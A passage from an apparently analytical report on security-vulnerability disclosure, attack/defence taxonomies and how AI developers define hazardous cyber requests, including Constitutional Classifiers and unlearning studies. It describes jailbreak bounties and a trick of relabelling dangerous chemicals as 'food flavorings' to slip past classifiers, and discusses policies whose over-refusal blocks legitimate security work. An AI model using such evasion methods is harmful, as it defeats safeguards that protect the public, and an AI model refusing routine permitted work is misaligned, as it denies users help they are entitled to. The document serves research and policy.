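If P is three times S, the chance of rediscovery has to exceed 75%. Rescorla thought rediscovery was much rarer than that. Researchers might still do good by using up the supply of flaws, but he found no clear sign that the supply was running out in data on several operating systems. *Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) did find a decline over seven and a half years in OpenBSD, a carefully maintained system.

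In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire (2004) argued that secrecy protects a hidden trap that an attacker meets once, but protects mass-market software poorly, because attackers can buy a copy, attack it thousands of times at home and tell one another what they learn. This is a good reason not to rely on secrecy for years, but it doesn't rule out keeping one flaw quiet for a few weeks while someone writes a patch.

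### How often do two people find the same flaw?

Much of the argument depends on r, and two 2017 studies estimated it quite differently. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart of RAND used data on more than 200 zero-day exploits that a private group had collected between 2002 and 2016. They checked when, if ever, someone else made each flaw public. The average flaw lasted 6.9 years, and in a typical year outsiders discovered and disclosed about 5.7% of the stock.

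In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris instead used more than 4,300 bug records from the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and the encryption library OpenSSL. They looked for flaws that more than one person had reported, and estimated that 15% to 20% of vulnerabilities had at least two independent finders within a year.

The studies counted different things. RAND studied flaws that professionals had turned into exploits and decided to keep, which probably favours obscure flaws. Herr and colleagues studied software whose makers pay for reports, so many people were looking in the same places, sometimes with the same tools. RAND could count a rediscovery only if it became public, so it would miss a foreign spy agency that found the same flaw and said nothing. Herr and colleagues could count a duplicate report only while the flaw was fairly new, since people stop reporting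 a flaw once a patch is out.

The gap between these estimates matters for policy. Automatic updates have made P much smaller for products like browsers. If P is a tenth of S, publication is worthwhile once r exceeds about 9%. RAND's one-year estimate is below that threshold, and the other is above it.

AI models probably raise r, because many people can now search the same code with the same few models. They also raise P, because attackers can use them to develop an exploit from a new patch before most users have installed the patch. Rescorla's inequality doesn't show which effect is larger.

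### What governments require

Governments both defend software and attack it, so they have their own reasons to want early knowledge of flaws.

The United States uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether agencies tell a product's maker about a flaw they have found or keep it secret for spying and police work. Under a charter that the White House published in 2017, a board of agencies weighs the risk to the public against the flaw's intelligence value, and reviews the flaws it keeps each year. The charter favours disclosure but allows exceptions, for instance when an agency bought the flaw under a confidentiality agreement. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence has reported that agencies disclosed 39 vulnerabilities in the 2023 fiscal year. The number they kept is secret, so outsiders cannot tell what share was disclosed.

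China's rules, in force since September 2021, go further. They require makers to report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about them. Researchers generally may not publish flaws before a fix exists, and they may not publish tools made for exploiting flaws or give unpublished details to anyone abroad except the maker. *Sleight of Hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), an Atlantic Council study, traces how the ministry shares its reports with bodies that include a part of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian spy agency. In late 2021, an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found the Log4j flaw and told the software's American maintainers, as coordinated disclosure requires. The ministry suspended a partnership with the company for not promptly reporting the flaw to the ministry as well.

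The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to report a flaw only if attackers are already exploiting it. They must also report severe security incidents. The Act set 11 September 2026 as the start date for both duties. A manufacturer has to send national response teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of having a fix. While legislators were negotiating the text in 2023, dozens of security experts warned in an open letter that the reporting rule would give many government bodies a running list of unpatched flaws, which spies could misuse or steal. The final text lets a response team delay passing on a report in exceptional cases.

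An American agency may keep an unpatched flaw secret, while a Chinese maker must report the same flaw to the government within two days. In Europe, the maker doesn't have to report it until attackers first exploit it.

### More flaws and less time

In February 2026, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 ordinary analysis tools and recent versions of open-source programs. With it, they found and validated more than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities, some decades old. People checked each of the first findings and wrote the patches by hand, but Anthropic later hired outside researchers because there were too many findings to handle alone. Carlini and colleagues warned that 90-day disclosure windows "may not hold up" against the speed and number of such discoveries.

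Maintainers have to read all these reports. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes how a small group of volunteers and contractors handles security for the web language PHP. Between July and mid-October, the team published 15 vulnerabilities and closed 106 reports that were wrong, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. Ruling out a false report written by AI takes as long as confirming a real one. The team has started using AI to sort and check the queue, but a person still makes each decision. Every deadline policy depends on somebody having time to read the report, and this is becoming the weakest assumption.

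Attackers also need less time to exploit a flaw after it is patched. Brandefense, a security company, estimates that a working proof of concept for a serious WordPress flaw was public within six hours of the patch in July 2026. Compared with that, the 30 days for which Project Zero withholds details after a fix looks long, and the delay may make no difference. Project Zero regards a public source-code patch as roughly equal to disclosure, because attackers compare the old and new code to see what changed. Publishing a fix for open-source software therefore reveals the flaw that day, whatever the disclosure policy.

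AI companies have responded differently. Google's AI bug-finder, Big Sleep, adopted Project Zero's deadlines and its early public notices. OpenAI's *Scaling Security with Responsible Disclosure* (2025) left timelines open-ended by default, on the grounds that AI will find more flaws and that complicated ones take longer to fix. This gives overworked volunteers more time, but it removes the pressure that Project Zero credits for its results. It also means that an AI company knows about a growing number of unpatched flaws in other people's software.

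### The PHP2Shell disclosure

The largest recent test of disclosure rules came in October 2026 with PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP that let an attacker run commands on some servers without logging in. By most estimates, about 70% of websites use PHP.

The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) gives a fairly unsparing account of the work to fix the main problem. A developer noticed the first signs of it in 2024, while fixing another problem that an audit had found. People suspected that an attacker might be able to use it, but nobody could show how. Every possible fix had drawbacks, the security team decided by consensus, and work stopped and restarted for months. The foundation calls this "a structural failure".

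On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security company Calif, working on an audit in an OpenAI programme, reported a working attack. OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day, and another company, Wiz, reported a further way to exploit the flaw on 24 August. This would be a remarkable coincidence under the 2017 estimates, but less so if Calif and Wiz both used the same OpenAI model, as *PHP2Shell* (Pearlman, 2026) reports. One famous flaw can't establish a new rate of rediscovery, but such events should become common if AI raises that rate.

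A working group then kept the secret for about ten weeks while developers changed some 200 files. The group planned to get fixes to the largest web hosts before the public release. On 20 October the plan came apart:

- Someone posted the two CVE numbers on a public forum, along with the range of affected versions and an exaggerated severity score.
- Calif mistakenly published a video of its own exploit at work.
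- The next morning Chainguard, a company that packages open-source software, published versions containing the fix about six hours before the planned release. It said that it was already seeing attempts to exploit the flaws.

Poireault (2026), in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*, reports that the PHP team had reserved the right to release early if details became public. The fixes came out at about 14:00 UTC on 21 October. (Poireault gives that as the planned time, while The Hacker News reports that the original plan was for 22 October.)

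Commentators disagree about whether the embargo worked. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, thinks it largely did, because the big hosts got their fixes and the expected mass break-ins didn't follow. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws but stumbled*, says the process was a model in some ways but "broke down" at the critical moment.

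The timing of the first attacks complicates both views. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October, three days before the forum post, so the public leaks can't have caused them. Whittaker suggests that skilled attackers either stole the details or found the flaws independently. If they stole the details, too many people knew them, but if they found the flaws themselves, ten weeks was too long. These explanations call for opposite remedies, and there isn't enough public evidence to choose between them.

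The known damage was modest given the reach of the flaws. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* describes the situation in late October, and *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reports 24 compromised firewalls in four countries. By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. The limited damage may be due partly to the embargo and partly to how hard the flaws were to exploit.

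Days later, however, the PHP team announced a related flaw before there was a fix, because an attack needs a very unlikely combination of settings, as Constantin (2026) explains in *PHP flags a third PHP2Shell flaw and skips the emergency fix*. On 19 November it patched seven more critical flaws. One of them existed because the October fix was incomplete, according to Arghire (2026) in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*.

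### The American clearinghouse

The US executive order of 2 June 2026 tries to organise some of this centrally. It directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA to set up an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, the clearinghouse is meant to discover and validate flaws, coordinate scanning so that participants don't duplicate work, and prioritise patches and help distribute them. Participation is voluntary, and Anthropic committed to it in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

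Such a body could help with the problem at PHP, where three organisations reported the same root cause and a small team had to work out that the reports overlapped. But the order left most of the design open, and Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, called the details sparse. A clearinghouse also needs a rule for what the NSA may do with an unpatched flaw that an AI company submits, because the agency breaks into foreign networks as well as helping to defend American ones. Makers and researchers who distrust that rule can decline to take part.

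### The invented flaw, day by day

Suppose Project Zero reports the invented flaw on day 0 and the library's maintainers release a fix on day 60. The table applies Project Zero's rules to this case.

| | Before the fix | Day 60: the fix is out | Day 90: the report is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1: how this class of flaw arises | Public | Public | Public |
| Level 2: which function in which version | For the maintainers only, though the library's name is public after a week | Anyone can work it out from the patch | Public |
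| Level 3: a proof of concept that crashes the program | For the maintainers only | Not yet published, but skilled readers of the patch can write one | Public |
| Level 4: a dependable exploit with delivery | Not needed for the report | Not published | Usually still not published |

Under CERT/CC's default, the notice would have appeared on day 45, fifteen days before the fix, unless the maintainers had negotiated more time.

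Information at levels 2 and 3 goes from secret to public without any change in its content. Only level 4 stays off-limits because of its content, and that is more a habit than a rule. Project Zero publishes proof-of-concept code because it usually needs substantial further work before anyone can use it in an attack. But such code needs much less work for many of the real flaws that Saebo and colleagues scored.

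Dates are also easy to apply. Two people who disagree about whether a piece of code is a proof of concept or an exploit can still agree that 90 days have passed. But disclosure rules work only when someone finds a particular flaw and chooses to follow them, so they don't cover general skills, new attack techniques that work against many programs, or people who would rather sell the flaws they find.

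### Applying a moving line to an AI model

A developer can't easily build this kind of boundary into a model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training. If training ends on day 30, the flaw is still secret, so there is no public text about it for unlearning to remove. The model may still be able to find the flaw by reading the library's code, as models did with PHP. If the developer trains the next model after day 90, the details are in the training data, but by then administrators want help checking whether their systems are safe. Removing the details would hurt those administrators and barely slow attackers, who can look them up. The developer could try to remove the general ability to find such flaws, but that is close to level 1, which disclosure rules have always left open.

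The rules fit better with decisions that a company can change from day to day. When its model finds a flaw in someone else's software, the company can report it privately to the maker and publish the details later, as Google does with Big Sleep. After a fix comes out, the company could have its model refuse to write exploits for that flaw for 30 days while people install the patch, then relax the restriction. Restricting exploits before the fix is harder because the safety classifier would need a list of embargoed flaws, which could itself do harm if it leaked. The PHP emergency began when someone posted little more than two catalogue numbers.

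Logs avoid some of this difficulty because an AI provider can search them afterwards. Once PHP2Shell was public, a provider could in principle have looked for customers who were developing attacks on the same part of PHP before 17 October, which might have shown whether the first attackers had found the flaw independently. The provider would have needed to keep its logs, but not to know in September that the subject was dangerous. However, logs of customers hunting for flaws in private code would contain details of unpatched vulnerabilities, which would make them valuable to a thief.

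## Can experts write a taxonomy that separates attack from defence?

Disclosure rules deal with one flaw at a time and don't cover general attack skills. Security specialists have catalogued those skills for well over a decade. Using a catalogue as the boundary, and restricting whatever it lists as an attack, works badly because attackers and system administrators do many of the same things. In February 2026, Linder and colleagues proposed rating each request on both its danger and its usefulness. Their framework captures differences that the catalogues miss, but it relies on some judgements that experts don't make consistently.

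### Catalogues of attack and defence

The best-known model of an attack is the Cyber Kill Chain, from the American arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense Informed by Analysis of Adversary Campaigns*, adapted the idea from US military targeting doctrine. They divided an intrusion into seven stages:

1. Reconnaissance: the attacker researches and chooses targets.
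2. Weaponization: the attacker packs an exploit and remote-control software into something deliverable, such as a PDF.
3. Delivery: the package reaches the target, for example by email.
4. Exploitation: the attacker's code runs.
5. Installation: the attacker sets up a lasting foothold.
6. Command and control: the compromised machine contacts the attacker's server for instructions.
7. Actions on objectives: the attacker does what they came to do, which is usually to steal data.

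Hutchins and colleagues wrote this for people defending networks against patient, well-funded intruders. An intruder has to get through every stage, so the defender needs to block only one. Even an attacker with a zero-day has changed just one stage, and defenders may still recognise the tools or servers reused in the others.

MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, created the more detailed ATT&CK in 2013. Its staff were staging mock attacks on part of MITRE's own network and wanted to record which kinds of behaviour the defenders had caught. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) defines "tactics" as an attacker's short-term goals and "techniques" as ways of achieving them. The first public version had 96 techniques. According to MITRE's October *Updates* (2026), the part covering company networks now has 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, under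 15 tactics.

D3FEND is a matching catalogue of defences. *Toward a Knowledge Graph of Cybersecurity Countermeasures* describes how Kaloroumakis and Smith built it at MITRE, largely from a sample of more than 500 patents. The NSA paid for the work, according to MITRE's *About the D3FEND Knowledge Graph Project*. Each entry explains how a countermeasure works and links it to the ATT&CK techniques it counters. The intended users include engineers who design security systems and investors who want to know whether a start-up's product is new.

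Kaloroumakis and Smith point out that a red team, which plays the attacker in exercises, needs expert knowledge of a countermeasure to evade it. Real intruders need the same knowledge, so even a catalogue that lists only defences is not a list of safe topics.

### Why an attack stage does not prove harm

The Kill Chain and ATT&CK help an analyst work out how far an attacker has got and what may come next. Both start from the assumption that somebody is attacking, so they don't help the analyst decide whether there is an attack at all.

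Strom and colleagues give the example of ipconfig, a Windows command that displays a computer's network settings. ATT&CK covers it because intruders use it to learn about the network they have entered, but support staff also use it constantly to fix connections. ATT&CK also includes the use of valid accounts, which employees log in to every day. Strom and colleagues warn that an alert for each of these events would be excessive, and that analysts need context to tell which ones are malicious. An AI model that refused to help with anything in ATT&CK could not help an IT department with routine tasks like these.

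The catalogue is also too narrow, because it documents behaviour seen in real attacks. Strom and colleagues refer readers to other MITRE catalogues for a fuller list of ways to attack software. A new technique will usually be missing until someone has used it and someone else has reported it.

MITRE revises ATT&CK several times a year, much faster than governments revise export controls. The October release added techniques that use AI. In April, MITRE split the tactic "Defense Evasion" into "Stealth" and "Defense Impairment" (MITRE, *Updates*, April 2026). The split was probably an improvement, but a developer whose refusal rules mentioned "Defense Evasion" would have had to rewrite them.

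For Linder and colleagues, the main problem is that neither ATT&CK nor D3FEND records how difficult a technique is or how much harm it would do. Two requests with the same classification can therefore deserve different answers.

### Five ratings for one request

Linder and colleagues developed their framework at the AI security company Irregular, with some funding from the UK AI Security Institute. It rates a request on five dimensions:

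| Dimension | What it measures | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the model would carry out by complying fully | None or almost none; minimal; meaningful; full or near-full automation |
| Offensive risk | The harm to expect if the user is an attacker | Negligible or none; low; medium; high; critical to catastrophic |
| Technical complexity | The expertise that a correct answer demonstrates | Non-expert; apprentice (about 1–3 years' experience); practitioner (3–10 years); expert (10 years or more) |
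| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve the user's security | Negligible; moderate; significant; essential |
| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often legitimate users make such a request | Extremely rare or never; quite uncommon; occasional; quite common; extremely common |

Contribution depends on how much work the attacker still has to do, not on how many steps are left. If an answer could help with several kinds of attack, the rating should reflect the one it would help most. Risk covers how far the harm could spread, how quickly it would happen, whether anyone would notice it and whether they could undo it. One example near the top of the scale is a request for help delaying a hospital's switch to emergency power.

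The danger of an answer depends on how much it raises an attacker's chance of success and on the harm that would follow. Contribution and complexity together roughly indicate the increase in that chance, and the risk rating covers the harm. The answer's value to defenders depends on its benefit and on how many people want it. Complexity affects both danger and value, since an expert-level answer can help an inexperienced defender as much as an inexperienced attacker.

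The framework deliberately ignores the reason a user gives, because an attacker can claim to be a penetration tester and the model usually can't check. Current models also handle such claims badly. *Defensive Refusal Bias*, which draws on 2,390 examples from a student cyber-defence competition, reports that models refused requests more often when the user said they had permission.

The drawback of ignoring stated reasons is that a tester with a signed contract gets the same rating as a criminal who asks for the same thing. Expected frequency helps a little, since a request that legitimate users rarely make is slightly more suspicious. But Linder and colleagues call frequency a weak signal, because defenders do rare things too. They suggest looser rules for users whose identity the provider has verified, which relies on evidence rather than the user's word.

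### How the experts chose the dimensions

The experts first wrote requests that they considered harmless, dual-use or malicious. They picked a trial set of dimensions, rated the requests on them and looked for counterexamples, meaning pairs of requests with identical ratings that a reasonable policy might treat differently. When they found one, they added a dimension or changed the boundaries between categories. They dropped dimensions that didn't help separate such pairs, and stopped once they could find no further obvious counterexamples.

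Kaloroumakis and Smith reached a similar method by trial and error. They first tried to design D3FEND by starting from general categories. When that failed, they built it up from individual patents.

Working from cases keeps the framework close to real requests, but the same people decided what a reasonable policy would do, which pairs counted as counterexamples and when to stop. Another group might have ended up with different dimensions. Linder and colleagues propose some additions, including how often attackers make a request and how much the answer adds to what the user could already do. Several worked examples in the published version also have a contribution rating of "primary execution", which is not on the scale.

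The field is young. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* defines categories of tasks that agents should refuse, and it also claims to be the first of its kind.

### From ratings to a policy

The five scales allow 1,600 combinations of ratings, and a developer has to decide which ones lead to a refusal. Linder and colleagues use decision trees, in which each rating leads to another question or to a final answer. They give three examples but recommend none, because the right choice depends on how much risk an organisation will accept.

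The strictest tree uses only two dimensions, risk and defensive benefit. It allows a request only if the risk is low and the benefit is at least moderate. (One row of the paper's results shows a refusal for a request that meets both conditions, so either the rule or the row is slightly wrong.) The tree refuses a request to improve the security settings of a company's internet domain because the experts rated the request as medium risk. Linder and colleagues agree that such a policy would block a lot of useful work.

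The other two trees use all five dimensions. The middle policy allows a request with a meaningful contribution, medium risk, apprentice-level complexity and significant defensive benefit if such requests are quite common among legitimate users, and refuses it if they are quite uncommon. So the outcome can depend entirely on expected frequency. Linder and colleagues consider this dimension highly subjective because experts judge it from their own careers, and they would prefer to measure it from real traffic.

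### Two requests about starting software

The paper's main example is the pair of requests for making software start automatically, one on a Cisco network device and one on a Windows computer. Intruders do both to keep their access after a restart, so ATT&CK assigns both to the same technique and the Kill Chain puts both under installation. The experts' ratings differ on three of the five dimensions:

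| | Cisco device | Windows computer |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution | Meaningful | Meaningful |
| Risk | Medium | Low |
| Complexity | Expert | Apprentice |
| Defensive benefit | Negligible | Negligible |
| Expected frequency | Quite uncommon | Quite common |

Administrators often set programs to start automatically on Windows, and antivirus software is likely to detect a malicious one. Detection is weaker on network devices, and fewer people have a good reason to change how these devices start. These differences seem real, and the attack-stage models don't include any of them.

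Even so, a provider following the strictest policy would refuse both requests, because both have a negligible defensive benefit. But most computer work isn't meant to improve security. Taken literally, the policy would also rule out converting image files between formats, which is another of the paper's examples of negligible benefit. A provider would presumably first set aside requests that have nothing to do with security, but the Windows request is hard to classify.

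### Where AI makes attacks cheaper

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, start from the resources an attacker needs. If an attack is difficult mainly because one stage takes experts months, AI that makes that stage much easier could let many more people attempt it. Help with a stage that was already easy makes much less difference.

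A team at Google DeepMind used records of more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks to choose seven typical kinds of attack, including phishing, malware and zero-day attacks. For each kind, they looked for bottlenecks, the stages that are hardest for the attacker, and chose tests of AI models that match those stages. They compare the method to measuring inflation, because it tracks how the price of a "basket" of typical attacks changes as AI improves.

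To check the bottlenecks, ten of Google's offensive security experts estimated the resources needed to repeat 13 famous attacks, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and SolarWinds. The experts had to imagine a Google specialist of average skill working without AI. A stage counted as a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the total resources.

| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of resources |
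|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 9 | 36% |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19% |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 18% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 10% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6% |
| Installation | 2 | 3% |

The sample is only 13 attacks, so one case can distort the averages. Including SolarWinds raises the average cost of the final stage from $16,500 to $525,000. Each expert estimated costs for only two attacks. Seven attacks had two independent estimates, and a second expert commented on the other six. The attacks were also exceptionally damaging, so ordinary crime may have different bottlenecks.

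The baseline is also dated. Attackers can now download open-weight models that write working exploits, so weaponization is probably easier for everyone than it was at the time of the survey. A new model that helps with weaponization may therefore add less than the 36% figure implies, and another stage may become the bottleneck. Anyone using this approach has to repeat the survey regularly.

Both requests in the paired example rank as unimportant under these averages, because installation is the stage that takes attackers the fewest resources. The averages also can't separate the Cisco request from the Windows one without a closer look at each technique. More importantly, the approach leaves out defenders. Finding unknown flaws and writing exploits are bottlenecks for attackers, but they are also slow, expensive work for penetration testers. Rodriguez and colleagues designed the approach to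 show where to test models and strengthen defences, rather than which requests to refuse.

### The invented flaw under both approaches

Suppose the library's maintainers have already fixed the memory-safety flaw, and a user asks an AI model for information at each of the four levels. The ratings below are plausible guesses, but the outcomes come from Linder and colleagues, who ran the same combinations of ratings through their three policies.

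| Request | Plausible ratings | Which policies allow it? | Does it relieve a bottleneck? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1: how this class of flaw arises | Almost no contribution, low risk, practitioner, significant benefit, quite common | All three | Barely, since textbooks explain it |
| Level 2: which function in which version | Minimal contribution, low risk, apprentice, moderate benefit, quite uncommon | The middle and most permissive ones | Slightly, by saving some research |
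| Level 3: a proof of concept that crashes the program | Meaningful contribution, medium risk, practitioner, moderate benefit, quite uncommon | Only the most permissive one | Not much, if the attacker wants to break in |
| Level 4: a dependable exploit with delivery | Meaningful contribution, high risk, expert, negligible benefit, quite uncommon | None | Yes, mainly weaponization, the most expensive stage |

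The approaches differ most at level 3. Code that only crashes the library leaves an intruder with nearly all the work of writing an exploit, so it contributes little to a break-in. But if the library runs on a public server, the crash itself may be the whole attack. The framework takes the highest contribution across the reasonable possibilities, so "meaningful" seems right. The middle policy would also allow the crash code if experts decided that it had significant benefit for checking patches and that defenders asked for it quite commonly.

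Before the fix, level 2 would deserve much higher ratings for risk and complexity, so a labeller who doesn't know whether a fix exists can't rate it correctly.

### Would two experts give the same ratings?

Linder and colleagues found only minor disagreement among their experts about contribution. On complexity, the experts disagreed about whether extracting data from a particular Windows system file takes an apprentice or a practitioner. Linder and colleagues recommend asking several experts and combining their answers.

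Researchers have measured agreement on ATT&CK labels more thoroughly, using scales where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect:

- *A Structured Cyber Threat Intelligence Dataset Using STIX 2.1 Entities* (2026) had two security researchers check whether existing labels were correct. Their agreement was 0.67.
- *Evaluating Open-Source LLMs for Multi-Label ATT&CK Technique Classification on CTI Reports* (2026) reports an average of 0.68 across 114 techniques, but 43% of the techniques fell short of the study's own quality threshold of 0.7.
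- *CTI2TTP* (2026) reached 0.76, with written guidelines for the kinds of case that had caused most disagreement.

So experts agree fairly well on which technique a text describes, and clear instructions probably help, but the name of a technique reveals little about harm. The framework needs something closer to judgements of severity, and these look less stable. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023) examined the most popular system for rating how serious a vulnerability is. When 59 evaluators repeated their ratings nine months later, 68% of them changed at least one severity rating. In the larger group, 85% thought the system inconsistent, but 80% still found it useful. The five dimensions may also be useful even if experts apply them inconsistently.

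Experts might agree more often if there were fewer categories. Those who scored proofs of concept for Saebo and colleagues often disagreed on the exact score but mostly agreed on whether it fell on the safe or the risky side. Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome*, a short summary of the framework, describes three levels for each dimension (low, moderate and high), while the full paper has four or five. Three would probably be easier to apply consistently, but a policy built on them could make fewer distinctions.

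Better agreement wouldn't help against attacks split across several requests, because the framework doesn't take into account the rest of the conversation or the user's history. Linder and colleagues say that providers also need systems that analyse requests together.

Experts also can't rate every request by hand, as they did for the paper, once a model has millions of users. Linder and colleagues leave automatic labelling to future work and suggest training classifiers on expert labels. Young and Moody used only AI judges, which also spared human labellers from reading harmful material. But agreement among models doesn't show that a security expert would agree with them.

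## Can an AI model write the definition?

Experts don't have time to label millions of requests, so developers increasingly give the work to AI models. Models can write and sort examples fairly well if people give them a careful policy. There is much less reason to trust them to decide which topics are hazardous. The evidence on cyber is also limited, because most of the best research concerns biological and chemical weapons.

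### Three jobs for a model

"Model-generated definition" can mean quite different things, depending on how much people leave to the model.

A model can expand a short set of rules written by people into thousands of examples of what to allow and block. *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (2026) does this for cybersecurity. Its policy blocks requests that aim to attack, deceive or harm, and allows defensive, educational or authorised ones. A model used these rules to generate 10 users and 200 situations, then 53,333 conversations. Although people set the rules and the number of examples, the model's output determined what an attack or a defensive request looks like in practice.

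A model can also label existing text, such as web pages that a developer might use for training. People still choose the rule, the text to label and how confident the model must be before it removes something.

Finally, a developer can supply only the word "cybersecurity" and have a model propose the categories it covers. Unless somebody checks those categories, no person has decided what the subject includes.

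### From a constitution to a classifier

Anthropic has published the most detailed account of expanding a policy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained safety classifiers from a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language. They worked roughly as follows:

1. People write the constitution, including both forbidden and permitted content. In the version for chemical weapons, the forbidden list includes purifying restricted chemicals, and the permitted list includes explaining high-school chemistry.
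2. A "helpful-only" model, which has had no training to refuse, writes requests in each category and both harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any accidental refusals.
3. Models translate and paraphrase the examples. They also disguise some of them with jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to get past its safeguards.
4. Developers add a large pool of ordinary harmless requests and train two classifiers. One reads the user's request, and the other reads the answer as it appears.
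5. Developers choose the score at which each classifier blocks something. Sharma and colleagues looked for thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping false alarms below fixed limits.
6. People and automated tools try to break the system.

For the first big test of its system, Anthropic invited 405 people to extract answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and offered up to $15,000 per report. After more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody had obtained all ten answers at even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the system was impractical because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic.

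An improved version used the chemical-weapons constitution, with a much longer permitted list. It blocked 95% of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by only 0.38 percentage points, while the computing required rose by 23.7%. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, participants in a bug bounty still found one universal jailbreak, a method that works on most questions in a domain.

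The successor fixes a weakness in reading requests and answers separately. Attackers had persuaded models to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", so that the answer looked harmless by itself. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, trained a classifier to read both sides together. They also added a cheap check of the main model's internal activity, which picks out the exchanges that need a closer look. The final system flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic, and testers found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,700 hours. (Experts outside the bounty programme did find some for an intermediate version, with a lot of effort and automated tools.)

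These papers tested only weapons questions. Anthropic uses similar classifiers for cyber, but the published success rates may not carry over, because a programmer investigating a crash does much of what an attacker would do, whereas a chemistry student rarely needs to purify a nerve agent. The low refusal rates are also averages over all users, most of whom never ask about chemistry. Sharma and colleagues found that false alarms rose more noticeably on chemistry questions, and a cyber classifier could easily have a low average refusal rate but still block legitimate work by most penetration testers.

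The tests also measure how hard the line is to cross and how often it hinders ordinary users. They don't show that the line is in the right place, which still depends on the people who wrote the constitution.

### Sorting the training data

Developers can also use a model's labels to remove hazardous text before training. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) does this for knowledge related to biological threats. A blocklist flags suspicious documents, and a classifier reviews them to reduce false alarms. Experts labelled the hazardous documents and the ordinary biology in the classifier's training data, while a language model labelled only the general text. This division seems sensible, since the experts handled the examples near the boundary and the model handled the easy ones.

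A cyber version would need many more expert labels, because so much ordinary text about software resembles hazardous text. In the closest test on cyber, *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o-mini to pick out relevant passages from two large text collections, then used those passages as a forget set for unlearning. The results were much worse than with an expert-made set.

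### Can a model write its own forget set?

Zhu and colleagues had more success when they asked GPT-4o-mini to write the text itself, given only the name of a subject. The model divided the subject into 10 subdomains and wrote 20 bullet points on each subdomain for each of four audiences: elementary school, high school, undergraduate and PhD. It then expanded these 800 points into 4,000 textbook chapters, and the researchers kept the 20,000 longest sentences.

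They tried this and other forget sets on two open-weight models with three unlearning methods. Their score rewards a fall on the WMDP test of hazardous knowledge and penalises a loss of general ability. For one of the models, dropping to the level of guesswork with no other damage would score about 20. Averaging their cyber results over all six combinations gives:

| Cyber forget set | Average score |
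|---|---|
| Textbook written by a model | 17.3 |
| Expert-made set from WMDP | 15.0 |
| Key facts listed by a model | 14.1 |
| Existing text selected by a model | 7.4 |
| Text from hacking competitions | 4.3 |

The model-written textbook leads the expert-written WMDP set only because of one combination, in which the WMDP set badly damaged the model's general ability. Without that combination, the WMDP set is slightly ahead, at 17.6 to 16.8. Zhu and colleagues are probably right to call the two comparable, and the textbook is far cheaper. They estimate that making an expert set could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

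But the model defined cybersecurity, which is much broader than hazardous cyber knowledge. A set that includes lessons for elementary-school children will contain a lot of level 1 material and advice on staying safe online. With an unlearning method called ELM, the textbook reduced a model's score on ordinary computer-security questions from 66% to 27%, while the experts' set reduced it to 43%. With another method, RMU, the score hardly changed with either set, so the damage depends on the method as well as the text.

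Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Domains to Instances*, had the model that was about to undergo unlearning write the forget set, so that the text would match that particular model's knowledge. They also used jailbreaks to get material it would not normally produce. With all three unlearning methods they tried, this set removed more biosecurity knowledge than the official WMDP set but less cyber knowledge. The model's cyber score fell from 47.2% to between 26.5% and 33.9%, compared with about 26% to 27% using the official set.

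Xu and colleagues blame the model's weak knowledge of cybersecurity, so stronger models might do better. Their results for the textbook approach are also weaker. With ELM, the textbook set lowered the cyber score only from 47.2% to 45.3%.

### The filter that recognised exam questions

An older experiment shows how a boundary can appear to work for the wrong reason. In *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024) compared dedicated unlearning methods with simple instructions to an unmodified model. For WMDP, they used a small model to check whether each question would suit "a general college biology or computer science exam". If it classified a question as unsuitable, they told the main model to give a random wrong answer.

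| | WMDP cyber questions (lower is better) | Ordinary computer-security questions (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 44.0% | 65% |
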